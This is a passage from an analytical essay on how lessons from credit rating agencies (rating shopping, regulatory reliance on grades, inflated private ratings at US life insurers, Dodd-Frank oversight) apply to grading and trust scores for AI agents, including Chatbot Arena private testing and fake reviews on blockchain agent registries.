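Later evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient itself, so Moody's and S&P didn't always follow a lenient rival. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

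The arrival of Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, made S&P's ratings more responsive to risk. So the effect of a new competitor probably depends on who pays it. For AI agents, adding another rater that developers can choose may do little good or even some harm, but developers would find it harder to use a rater paid by buyers or a public body as another chance at a top grade.

### Testing 27 models and publishing one score

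A developer can also shop for a grade from a single rater by submitting many versions of its product and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, has allowed this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Some developers had tested unreleased models under anonymous labels and kept the scores private. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. Google tested 10, and the audit found no academic lab that had done so.

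To see how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but developers who shop for scores exploit this noise. The margins were about 20 points on either side, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

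The size of the real advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but they give inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects that gain to shrink to zero as new votes come in. In its view, any larger gain has to come from a better model, and a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

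New votes remove the luck, but they can't remove a bias toward models that suit the test. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a model, both serious candidates for release, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The higher-scoring version may have been better at everything, or only at pleasing people who vote on Chatbot Arena.

Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to LMArena that was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena acknowledged this in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

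Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that their model appeared in unusually few comparisons. LMArena denies favoring large companies and says it helped test nine unreleased Cohere models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

The rules have improved since then. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the policy as of April 30. Under that policy, a score from anonymous testing stays marked "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that lets Arena show a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the result. Arena also lists the models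 it has retired, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

Chatbot Arena has not adopted the two main proposals on private testing, to publish every score and to set a public limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time. Developers may still test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. This matters for trust scores because Hashgraph Online's method gives Chatbot Arena results the largest default weight of any input.

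### Reviews that cost less than a cent

The same method also counts feedback from ERC-8004, the blockchain registries where people and programs can post ratings of agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registry entry on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
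| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing the flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from a common source, sometimes through other wallets. A company that sets up wallets for its customers might create a similar pattern, so the true share of fakes could be lower. But in the largest groups, reviewers also worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks much more like the work of a program than of customers.

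The registry's only rule against fake reviews is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it, and either can get around this by opening a new wallet. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of the entries on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that customers normally use to buy an agent's services there.

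Changing an agent's score takes very little. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. A cap of 100 points would stop that trick but not the cheaper one of adding top scores. If an agent has *n* reviews averaging *m*, the number of 100s it needs to reach an average of 90 is:

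*n* × (90 − *m*) / (100 − 90)

An agent with three reviews averaging 80 needs three fake reviews. The median agent on all three blockchains needed only one. On Base, one fake review would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received about 70 cents in payments.

Fake reviews can also lower a score. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviews and recalculated the average for each agent that still had others. At the median, the flagged reviews had raised an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

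ERC-8004's raw average isn't meant to be relied on. The specification warns that unfiltered feedback invites fake reviewers, and leaves the filtering to other services. But the systems that would judge the reviewers don't exist yet, so a score that counts this feedback, such as Hashgraph Online's, needs its own filter.

Honest votes may not help much either, if people vote for what they like. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. An AI model judged three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The judged quality had almost no correlation with an agent's upvotes (0.03) or its "karma", the site's measure of reputation (0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents with low-quality comments and 116 for those with high-quality comments.

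Three comments are a small sample, and good comments don't show that an agent is safe with a payment card. A second AI model mostly agreed with the first, but the two may share some blind spots. Even so, a correlation this close to zero is a strong reason not to treat popularity as a sign of quality.

Chard and colleagues also simulated a rating system with dishonest members. It identified bad agents well while most raters were honest, but failed abruptly once honest raters lost their majority. In the ERC-8004 data, flagged reviewers were a majority on all three blockchains.

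### Recording every attempt

The most direct remedy for grade shopping is a public register of rating requests. Before testing starts, the rater would record the developer, the exact configuration, the version of the test and the date. Each entry would end with a published grade or a note that the developer had withdrawn. Raters would have to agree to grade only what is in the register, and an independent body would have to run the register.

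Publishing every result turns the extra tests from a problem into an advantage. If all 1,000 agents in the example go to three independent raters and buyers see all three grades, the result looks like this:

| Number of As | Safe agents | Unsafe agents | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 583 | 13 | 2% |
| 2 | 194 | 58 | 23% |
| 1 | 22 | 86 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 43 | 98% |

An agent with three As now has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 16 percent when the developer could publish any single A. An agent with only one A is probably unsafe, but a developer that could hide the other two grades would present it as A-rated.

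The register needs to count informal previews as requests. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* reports that Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, testified that issuers of structured debt would invite agencies to preview a pool of loans and give a preliminary view. If the register began only when a developer signed a contract, developers would shop for grades before signing.

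A register also can't show what developers do on their own computers. If a rater publishes its whole test, a developer can run 27 versions through it and register only the one that scores best, much as bankers used S&P's software to design CDOs. The rater should therefore publish only the scoring rules and use new, private tasks for the official grade. Luck in the practice runs then doesn't carry over to that grade, just as it doesn't when Chatbot Arena collects new votes.

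Developers whose agents fail should be able to fix the problem and try again without the first result counting against them forever. The register could show each result, including the failure, next to the configuration that was tested. To stop developers from relabeling the same agent until it passes, the register should list all versions of a product together and describe what changed between them.

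None of this stops catering, where raters loosen their standards to win business. If three raters have all done this, a complete public record will show three As. Griffin and colleagues recommend that credit rating agencies publish their main assumptions, data, methods and fees, along with any adjustments they make outside their models. Raters of agents could do the same. People could then at least see when a rater suddenly changed its standards soon after a rival gave a more generous grade.

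Unsolicited ratings are a better check on catering because the developer doesn't choose the rater. In structured finance, SEC Rule 17g-5 is meant to make them possible by giving other agencies the same data as the agency the issuer hired. Unsolicited ratings are easier to produce for AI agents on sale, and AIRQ already scores agents it picks from the market. But an uninvited rater usually can't test a version built for a single customer, and a rater that sells other services might use a bad unsolicited grade to pressure the developer into becoming a client.

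For user reviews, Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment or a task that others can verify. They also recommend using a median or trimmed mean instead of a plain mean, limiting how much any one reviewer counts, and treating wallets funded from the same source as one reviewer. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a limit per reviewer would make that pointless. A median is little affected by a few extreme reviews, but it doesn't help if most of the reviewers are fake.

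Requiring a payment adds only a transaction fee to the cost of a fake review if a developer uses its own wallets to buy its agent's services. When it pays $1 for a service, the dollar comes straight back. Xiong and colleagues suggest making reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the review. A marketplace could also verify its customers' identities, although this would give up some of the openness that blockchain registries were meant to provide.

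Even a verified customer can only report what they noticed. Someone who hires an agent to book a flight will know if it chose the wrong date, but may never learn that it sent their passport details to a stranger. Reviews from real buyers can therefore help a rater measure how often an agent completes a job, but the rater needs to test separately for leaks and other hidden harms.

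## Limiting what laws, contracts and software do with a grade

Developers fake reviews and shop for grades because a good grade earns them money. Some of that money comes from customers, who will pay more for an agent they have reason to trust. But laws, contracts and software can also reward a high grade directly, which makes it worth having even if nobody believes it.

### How a rule gives a grade its own value

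In 1936, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators later wrote similar rules, and from 1975 a broker's required capital, the owners' money it keeps to absorb losses, depended on the ratings of its bonds. Private contracts can have the same effect. A pension fund's mandate, its written instructions to the people who invest its money, may forbid bonds below investment grade.

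Such rules made mortgage securities more attractive before 2008. According to the Mercatus Center history, a bank needed capital equal to 4 percent of the mortgages it held, but only 1.6 percent of any mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank with $100 million of mortgages therefore needed $4 million. Suppose it exchanged them for securities backed by the same loans, $90 million of them rated AA or better and the rest lower:

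required capital = 0.016 × $90 million + 0.04 × $10 million = $1.84 million

The requirement falls by more than half, although the borrowers and their houses are the same.

The law professor Frank Partnoy called this kind of benefit a "regulatory license" in 1999. He argued that rating agencies mainly sell access to favorable legal treatment, which only officially recognized agencies can offer. This would explain why the agencies had prospered since the 1970s even though their ratings seemed to add little to what bond prices already showed. If he is right, a poor record won't ruin an agency, because its clients still need the license.

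The license helps explain why the agencies kept most of their business after 2008, but it can't fully explain the demand for ratings. Investors bought Moody's ratings for 27 years before the 1936 rule, and corporate ratings still rank companies fairly well by their risk of default.

Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris turned the argument into a formal model in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, published in 2013. In their model, a rule that favors high ratings always increases the number of high ratings. If the rule attaches a small benefit to a high rating, ratings can become more or less informative, depending on factors such as the mix of good and bad issuers. If the benefit is large enough, the agency stops analyzing issuers and just sells high ratings.

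A simplified version shows why. Suppose an agency has 100 possible clients, 60 sound and 40 weak, and analyzing each one costs $20,000. A sound issuer will pay $100,000 for a AAA that sets it apart from the weak ones. A new rule then makes any AAA worth an additional amount *L*, whether or not the issuer deserves it. The agency can analyze everyone and sell 60 honest AAAs, or skip the analysis and sell 100 AAAs that contain no information:

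honest profit = 60 × ($100,000 + *L*) − 100 × $20,000

inflated profit = 100 × *L*

| Value of the license (*L*) | Honest profit | Inflated profit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 million | $0 |
| $50,000 | $7 million | $5 million |
| $100,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $150,000 | $13 million | $15 million |

Once the license is worth more than $100,000, the agency earns more by rating everyone AAA. Investors know that these ratings are uninformative but want them anyway because of the rule. More skeptical investors therefore make little difference here, though they would discourage rating inflation in an ordinary market.

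### When a downgrade crosses a legal line

Rules tend to grant benefits at a threshold, so a small change in a grade can have a large effect. Until 2021, US life insurers had to hold capital equal to 1.26 percent of a bond's value if it had any BBB grade and 4.46 percent if it had any BB grade. A two-notch fall from BBB+ to BBB- didn't change the requirement, but a one-notch fall from BBB- to BB+ raised it from $1.26 million to $4.46 million for a $100 million bond.

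An insurer that is short of capital may have to sell a bond whose rating falls below the line, and other insurers may be selling the same bond for the same reason. Life insurers own roughly 30 percent of US corporate bonds, according to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a 2011 study by Ellul and colleagues, which found that regulatory constraints led insurers to sell downgraded corporate bonds in fire sales, at unusually low prices.

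A change in a rule that uses ratings can have the same effect as a downgrade. Banks had been barred from buying junk bonds since 1936, and in 1989 the ban was extended to savings institutions. They had to sell large holdings, and the junk-bond market slumped.

Thresholds in private contracts can be just as dangerous. When the large agencies downgraded the insurer AIG on September 15, 2008, its contracts on mortgage CDOs required it to hand over billions of dollars more in collateral. It couldn't raise the money, and the government rescued it the next day.

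Removing the threshold has a drawback too. Gschossmann and colleagues also cite research that found that after regulators removed capital requirements for insurers' mortgage securities, insurers kept more of their downgraded securities, especially if they were short of capital. That means fewer forced sales, but it leaves more of the risk with the insurers least able to bear it.

### Private ratings at US life insurers

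Life insurers are also central to a current dispute over whether private letter ratings are inflated. An agency discloses these ratings only to the party that pays for them and perhaps a few others. When regulators calculate an insurer's required capital, they treat a private rating the same as a public one.

US states regulate insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's old capital rules had only six categories of bonds. AAA and A- bonds both required capital of 0.39 percent, so insurers had a reason to buy the riskiest, highest-yielding bonds in each category. The NAIC proposed a finer scale in 2017, and 20 categories took effect at the end of 2021. An insurer now needs 0.16 percent for a AAA bond and 1.02 percent for an A- bond. Insurers that had bought the riskiest bonds in each category faced the largest increases.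 They could switch to safer bonds or find a rater willing to grade risky ones more generously.

Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds have grown tenfold and reached $478 billion in 2025, or 8 percent of the assets in their general accounts, according to *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Among insurers with more than $1 billion in assets, those facing larger increases in capital charges moved further into private ratings. This shift had begun by 2018, three years before the new charges applied. Companies say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but an insurer's need for confidentiality shouldn't depend on how a new capital formula treats its bonds.

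Gschossmann and colleagues found the same pattern, and it was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare. But they estimated that the new rules had created only about $33 billion of additional demand for privately placed debt with private ratings by the end of 2024. That was about 8 percent of the privately rated bonds life insurers held, so most of the growth probably had other causes, such as the boom in private lending.

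The two studies also found different timing. In the Chicago paper, the effect of the new charges peaks in 2021 and disappears by 2025. Drexler and Polacek suggest that the decline is partly due to a rule that has required insurers since 2022 to give regulators the reasoning behind each private rating. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the effect kept growing after 2021, which makes the disclosure rule a less convincing explanation.

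### How inflated the private ratings are

Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar features. Drexler and Polacek equate this to about three rating notches, but they don't attribute all of it to rating inflation. Investors also demand more interest on bonds that are hard to sell, and credit ratings aren't supposed to measure how easily a bond can be sold.

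They therefore looked at defaults separately. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable public ones, equivalent to about one notch of inflation. They also split the sample at BBB+. Among the investment-grade bonds in the safer half, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches. They found no inflation in the riskier half.

Liquidity was measured by how much a bond's price fell when insurers sold it. If insurers sold their entire holding of a bond, the yield buyers demanded would rise by about 0.47 percentage points more for a privately rated bond. One notch of additional default risk, from BBB to BBB-, adds about 0.57 points. Together these account for 1.04 of the 1.26 points. Some of the liquidity problem may come from the private rating itself, since a buyer who can't see or doesn't trust the rating will want a discount.

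The buyers seem to have understood the risk. Private bonds were no more likely to default than public bonds with the same yield. So insurers collected extra interest for the extra risk, but the inflated rating meant they didn't need extra capital to cover it. On $100 million of bonds, 1.26 percentage points is $1.26 million a year.

Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter, some with public ratings and others with private ones. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower. The new rules made the affected insurers' portfolios look safer, but about half of that improvement disappears after correcting for inflated ratings.

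A third study, *Rating Without Market Discipline* by Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, appeared in mid-2026 and attracted the most attention. Institutional Investor reports that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to become impaired as public ones with the same rating, yet agencies downgraded them less often. An insurer records an impairment when it no longer expects to recover a bond's full value. Bonds that moved from the regulators' own rating office to a private rater were more than four times as likely to be upgraded as downgraded. The researchers estimated that accurate ratings would require $4.5 billion more capital.

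KBRA (2026), an agency that issues both public and private ratings, maintains that it uses the same methods for both. In a reply to the Columbia study, three of its staff, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), note that the study converts the difference in impairments into 2.5 to 3.3 notches of inflation. They object that:

- An impairment is an accounting entry, not a default, and the study counts a $1 impairment the same as one of several million dollars.
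- The strongest results come from speculative-grade bonds, about 10 percent of privately rated holdings, but the capital estimate assumes two notches of inflation for all of them.
- The main data don't identify the agency behind each rating, so they can't show which agencies are lenient.
- Even the study's own estimate, which they put at $4 billion, is only about 0.5 percent of the industry's capital.

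They also dismiss the study's finding that agencies active in private ratings have less experienced analysts. They point out that the large agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the financial crisis.

The Chicago paper, published three months later, partly answers the first objection because it measures defaults. Both studies conclude that private ratings are too high, but the Chicago paper found the inflation in the safer bonds, while the Columbia evidence is strongest for the riskier ones. Only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted in the Chicago data, too few to settle which ratings are too high. The paper also counts a bond as defaulted when an insurer reports it in the lowest regulatory category, which usually depends on the bond's rating. If private raters are slow to downgrade, some failures won't be counted.

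The objection about size is fair for the industry as a whole but less reassuring about individual companies, because the Columbia researchers found that private ratings are concentrated among the largest insurers with the most high-yield bonds.

Changing who pays for an AI agent's rating doesn't help if the new payer also gains from a high grade. In the early 1970s, S&P's investor-paid bond ratings were lower than Moody's issuer-paid ones, presumably because investors wanted to know which bonds to avoid. But a life insurer that has already chosen a bond wants a high rating, because that lowers its capital charge. Suppose a hospital pays a rater to grade its scheduling agent, and the hospital's insurer cuts its premium by $50,000 if the agent gets a B or better. The hospital then has a financial reason to want a high grade, even though it is the agent's user.

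### Whether regulators can overrule a rating

Regulators can now stop using a private or public rating that they consider unreasonable, under a change the NAIC adopted in 2024. The change was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the computer systems weren't ready in December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Highlights* (2026). KBRA still described the power as delayed in June 2026. By August the systems were complete and the process was operational, according to *NAIC Report* (2026) by Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues and the NAIC minutes from that month.

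Regulators probably won't challenge ratings often. To qualify, a rating must differ from their own view by at least three notches, according to JD Supra's *Private Credit Fund Investments*, and an NAIC brief reserves the process for "the most egregious circumstances". State regulators make the final decision, and insurers can appeal. If private ratings are one notch too high on average, as the Chicago estimate suggests, most inflated ratings won't qualify.

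The evidence regulators may use is more promising. They can compare a bond's rating with other agencies' ratings of similar bonds, do their own analysis, or check whether the bond's yield is unusually high for its grade. In the Chicago data, yields tracked defaults much better than private ratings did. An AI agent has no market price, so the nearest substitute would be insurance claims or logs of failures in use.

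### Where AI verdicts are gaining legal and practical force

No law yet rewards a letter grade for an AI agent the way capital rules reward a AAA rating, but lawmakers have begun to attach consequences to private judgments about AI developers, mostly through licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Weil describes several versions. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general. Connecticut enacted a pilot program in the spring of 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certification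 will help a company defend itself in court but won't shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In its December story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, which makes it hard to judge whether an auditor is suited to the job.

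A customer's purchasing policy can also turn a grade into a license to sell. If a large company accepted only models with a RiskRubric grade of B or better, a developer whose model scored just below a B would value one more point far more than a point elsewhere on the scale. A government department could create the same incentive by writing a minimum grade into its contracts.

Hood's draft protocol, AGTP-TRUST, makes the most direct use of scores for agents. Hood expects software to consult an agent's score when deciding what the agent may do. Hood doesn't prescribe a threshold and describes the score as "one of several inputs", but lists some common patterns. A service might accept every request from agents above a certain score and send other agents' requests to a person for review. It might give low-scoring agents fewer permissions, or refuse to let anyone delegate work to them.

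| Scheme | What it judges | What a good result brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The largest frontier developers | Compliance with a federal audit requirement | Bill in the US House |
| SB 813 | Developers | Protection from some lawsuits | Failed |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies | Help in court, without full protection | Enacted |
| White House accord | Six companies | Fulfillment of a voluntary commitment | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 |
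| Purchasing rule based on RiskRubric | Models, with agents planned | Access to a customer | Up to each buyer |
| AGTP-TRUST | Individual agents | More authority to act | Draft |

Most of these schemes assess developers, and buyers could easily overlook that a certificate for a company is weak evidence about any one configuration of its agents. A developer may have excellent procedures for managing risk and still sell an agent that becomes dangerous when a customer connects it to a payment system.

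### What happens when software enforces the threshold

Software could make the effects of a downgrade much more abrupt than they are for bonds. Suppose 500 online shops automatically refuse any agent scoring below 0.70. The score of a shopping agent with 200,000 users then falls from 0.71 to 0.69, perhaps because of noise in the latest tests. All 500 shops turn the agent away within minutes, even though no one at any of them has decided it is unsafe.

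A hard threshold also gives attackers a target. Fake reviews on blockchain registries cost so little that a competitor could try to push an agent just below the threshold with false complaints. That could work against any score that counts such reviews, as Hashgraph Online's does.

Software also needs a plan for missing scores. In June 2026, the NAIC discovered that hackers had broken into its systems. Some rating agencies paused their data feeds, and from June 18 the NAIC stopped assigning new regulatory grades to insurers' investments, as Recamara reports in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach* (2026). The feeds weren't fully restored until August. Insurers could tolerate a delay of several weeks because they report their holdings only periodically. In a similar outage, a shop that checks a score before every purchase would have to turn away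 all agents or accept them unchecked. It would do better to decide in advance what an agent without a current score may do. For example, it could let the agent browse and fill a basket but not pay.

Under Hood's draft, software accepts scores only from issuers it recognizes. This keeps out invented scores, but someone has to draw up the list of recognized issuers. If thousands of services copied one popular list, its author would have much the same power the SEC had when it chose the first NRSROs.

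### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest protection is to combine the grade with facts that the rater doesn't control. The NAIC has done this in its new capital charges for collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs, which pool corporate loans. The charge still depends on a tranche's rating, but a tranche rated BBB- or lower gets a surcharge of 11.77 percentage points if it makes up 4 percent or less of the deal, because losses can wipe out such a thin slice quickly. Anyone can measure a tranche's thickness, and a rater can't change it. A lenient rater could still help an issuer avoid the surcharge, but only by rating the tranche above BBB-.

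A company can apply the same idea to agents by setting some limits that hold regardless of grade. For example, a finance department could require a person to approve every payment above $10,000, even if the agent has an A. A mistaken A would then cost at most $10,000 per payment. The department should also limit the daily total, since an agent could otherwise make a hundred payments of $9,999.

Whoever relies on a grade must also check that it is real. NAIC staff reviewed one part of insurers' financial statements for 2025, checking investments that insurers had reported with a grade from the regulators' own office to reduce their capital charges. In 57 percent of cases, the office had given no grade or a worse one, according to Baysinger and colleagues. Some may have been honest errors. For agents, the digital signatures in Hood's draft would prevent this problem, provided the software checks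 them.

Lawmakers can limit reliance by treating a certificate as evidence rather than immunity. Suppose a developer expects to pay $5 million a year in damages. A certificate that blocks all such lawsuits is worth up to that much to the developer, whatever it reveals about safety, so the developer has a strong reason to find the most lenient IVO. Immunity also makes errors harder to discover, because lawsuits are one way outsiders learn how a product failed. Connecticut's approach is better in both respects because a certified company gets some help in court, but an injured customer can still try to show that the certificate was undeserved or covered a different configuration.

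Gradual thresholds would reduce the sudden effects of a small change. Instead of giving an agent a $10,000 spending limit at 0.70 and nothing below it, a shop could raise the limit steadily from zero at a score of 0.50 to $10,000 at 0.90:

limit = $10,000 × (score − 0.50) / 0.40

An agent that slips from 0.71 to 0.69 then loses $500 of its limit, which falls from $5,250 to $4,750.

But life insurers' experience shows that a finer scale doesn't stop grade inflation. Moving from six categories to 20 made the jumps at the old boundaries smaller, and Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found insurers sought less risk in publicly rated bonds afterwards. But because every notch now mattered, demand for generous private ratings increased. A gradual threshold therefore works best with public grades from raters that the developer can't choose.

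The last option is to let a person overrule the grade. This needs safeguards because people tend to overrule in one direction. At the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, most adjustments made outside the model favored the issuer. A company could let any security officer reduce an agent's permissions immediately, but require a second person's approval and a written reason to increase them beyond what the grade allows.

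What triggers a review also matters. The NAIC wants to end "blind" reliance on rating agencies and has proposed comparing their ratings, and it might stop accepting an agency whose ratings persistently differ from the others'. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that S&P warned of "herd behavior" if agencies had to worry about differing from one another. Fitch recommended judging them by past defaults and rating changes. The agencies have an obvious interest in lighter supervision, but the concern is reasonable. If a rater of AI agents could lose its approval for giving an unusually low grade, it might keep quiet about a weakness that the others had missed. Reviewing raters whose A-rated agents fail too often would avoid this, although the evidence would take longer to gather.

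### The case for giving grades some consequences

Some might object that people won't put money or effort into a grade that has no consequences. Testing an agent for the sample grade B could cost $12,000 or more, and a developer has little reason to pay for that if no customer, insurer or court will care about the result. Raters would have less income to spend on better tests, and the developers with the weakest agents would not seek a grade. In the model by Opp, Opp and Harris, a modest regulatory benefit can even make ratings more informative.

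Regulators have practical reasons to rely on grades too. The Mercatus Center history recommends that they stop giving ratings legal force and make each financial institution justify the safety of the bonds it holds. Congress moved federal agencies in that direction in 2010, but state insurance regulators still use ratings because they can't analyze every bond themselves. A small business that wants to use an agent but has nobody who can test it would rely on a grade for the same reason.

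This is a good argument for some consequences, but they don't have to depend on a high grade. A rule can reward a developer for taking the test and publishing the result. Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene grades, but a restaurant with a B could stay open, and customers decided for themselves how much the grade mattered.

A large buyer of AI agents could do something similar by requiring every supplier to pay into a common testing fund, accept a rater it didn't choose, and publish the grade, whatever it is. Raters would have a steady income, and developers couldn't avoid the test. Developers would still want an A, because the buyer would prefer agents that had one. But a wrong A would hurt the buyer, so it would have a reason to read the test results behind the grade and to drop a rater whose grades prove inaccurate.

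## Overseeing the raters: what the Dodd-Frank reforms did

A buyer can drop a rater whose grades prove inaccurate, but the errors may take years to appear. Until then, someone else has to check that the rater follows its own method and resists pressure from its clients. Congress gave the SEC that job for credit ratings in 2006, when it created a registration system for NRSROs. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made the system much stricter.

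Parts of the Dodd-Frank Act changed the law on lawsuits immediately, but the SEC didn't adopt most of the detailed rules until August 2014. Some of the best-known rules on conflicts of interest are older than the Act.

### Examiners who may not judge the ratings

Dodd-Frank required the SEC to set up an Office of Credit Ratings and to examine every NRSRO at least once a year. The office opened in 2012. Its examiners cover eight areas, including whether an agency follows its own methods, how it manages conflicts of interest and how it handles complaints. The staff publishes a report each year, most recently in April 2026.

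Examiners can't decide whether a rating is right, because the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. An agency could therefore pass every examination by applying a poor method consistently. The SEC (2025) warns in its staff report on the 2024 examinations that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves.

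The 2024 examinations still found apparent violations at eight of the ten registered agencies. One agency had failed to apply all the relevant methods to a borrower, and several rating committees missed the error over about five years. At one of the three largest agencies, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency itself reported the problem to the SEC and eventually dismissed the analyst.

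The report groups the agencies by size but doesn't name them. Investors can learn that a small agency may have let sales staff influence its ratings, but not which one.

In 2013, examiners found that six agencies hadn't followed their own methods when setting ratings and nine hadn't kept adequate records of rating actions (Carrier Management, 2013). The 2024 report describes fewer such failures, but examiners choose what to focus on each year, so the counts are a weak measure of progress.

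The SEC does name agencies when it brings a case. Its *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists orders against six agencies, including the three largest, on September 3, 2024. Their staff had discussed ratings in text messages that the agencies failed to keep, and the penalties came to more than $49 million. A missing message is much easier to prove than a careless rating, but it can still matter because investigators often learn from analysts' messages that a rating was doubtful.

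### Keeping sales away from analysis

Dodd-Frank requires agencies to have effective internal controls and to give independent directors at least half the seats on their boards. Under the SEC's 2014 rules, anyone who takes part in sales or marketing must stay out of rating decisions. If an analyst leaves to work for a company they recently rated, the agency has to review the rating for signs that the analyst favored the company.

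The separation doesn't always hold. In the 2024 examinations, the SEC staff found that a senior employee with a sales role at a small agency had told an analyst that many ratings needed action. The agency then hurriedly called an unscheduled rating committee. It denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but accepted that such conversations could at least look improper. A year earlier, examiners had found a small agency that evaluated its analysts in a way that rewarded speed regardless of quality. The agency dropped the system, but the staff still saw weaknesses that could affect its ratings.

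Small firms have particular trouble with this rule because the founder may be both the best analyst and the main salesperson, so Dodd-Frank lets the SEC exempt small agencies from the separation. The SEC has also granted three temporary exemptions from parts of the rules on boards.

### Published methods and rating histories

An agency must now publish a standard form with each public rating that gives the version of the method, the main assumptions and the rating's limitations. It also has to define every symbol and use it consistently for all the types of debt it rates. But it doesn't have to say what default rate a letter stands for. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study such a requirement, and in September 2012 the SEC's staff advised against pursuing it.

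Publishing a method gives regulators something to enforce, even if they can't judge whether the method is good. In 2011, S&P told investors that it used one calculation to rate certain commercial mortgage securities, but it used a more lenient one. In January 2015 it agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million and two states another $19 million, and to stop rating the main type of these deals for a year. The SEC only had to show that S&P had misdescribed its calculation to investors, not that the lenient calculation was wrong.

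Agencies must also publish their rating histories for free in a machine-readable format. They may wait a year before adding a rating that the issuer paid for, and two years for other ratings. Researchers can use these files to count failures without relying on the agency's own statistics, provided the files are complete. In the 2024 examinations, regulators found that one large agency had left out a significant number of ratings in one category for several years. If the missing ratings had done worse than the rest, the agency's record would have looked better than it was.

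Another rule, from 2009, deals with the undocumented adjustments that enlarged the AAA tranches of CDOs. When an agency relies heavily on a model to rate a structured security and then assigns a rating materially different from the one the model implies, it must record why. Examiners found in 2024 that two agencies had failed to do this for at least one security. One argued that the model wasn't a substantial part of its decision. The examiners disagreed after reading the file and interviewing the analysts.

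### Raters nobody hired, and the lottery that never happened

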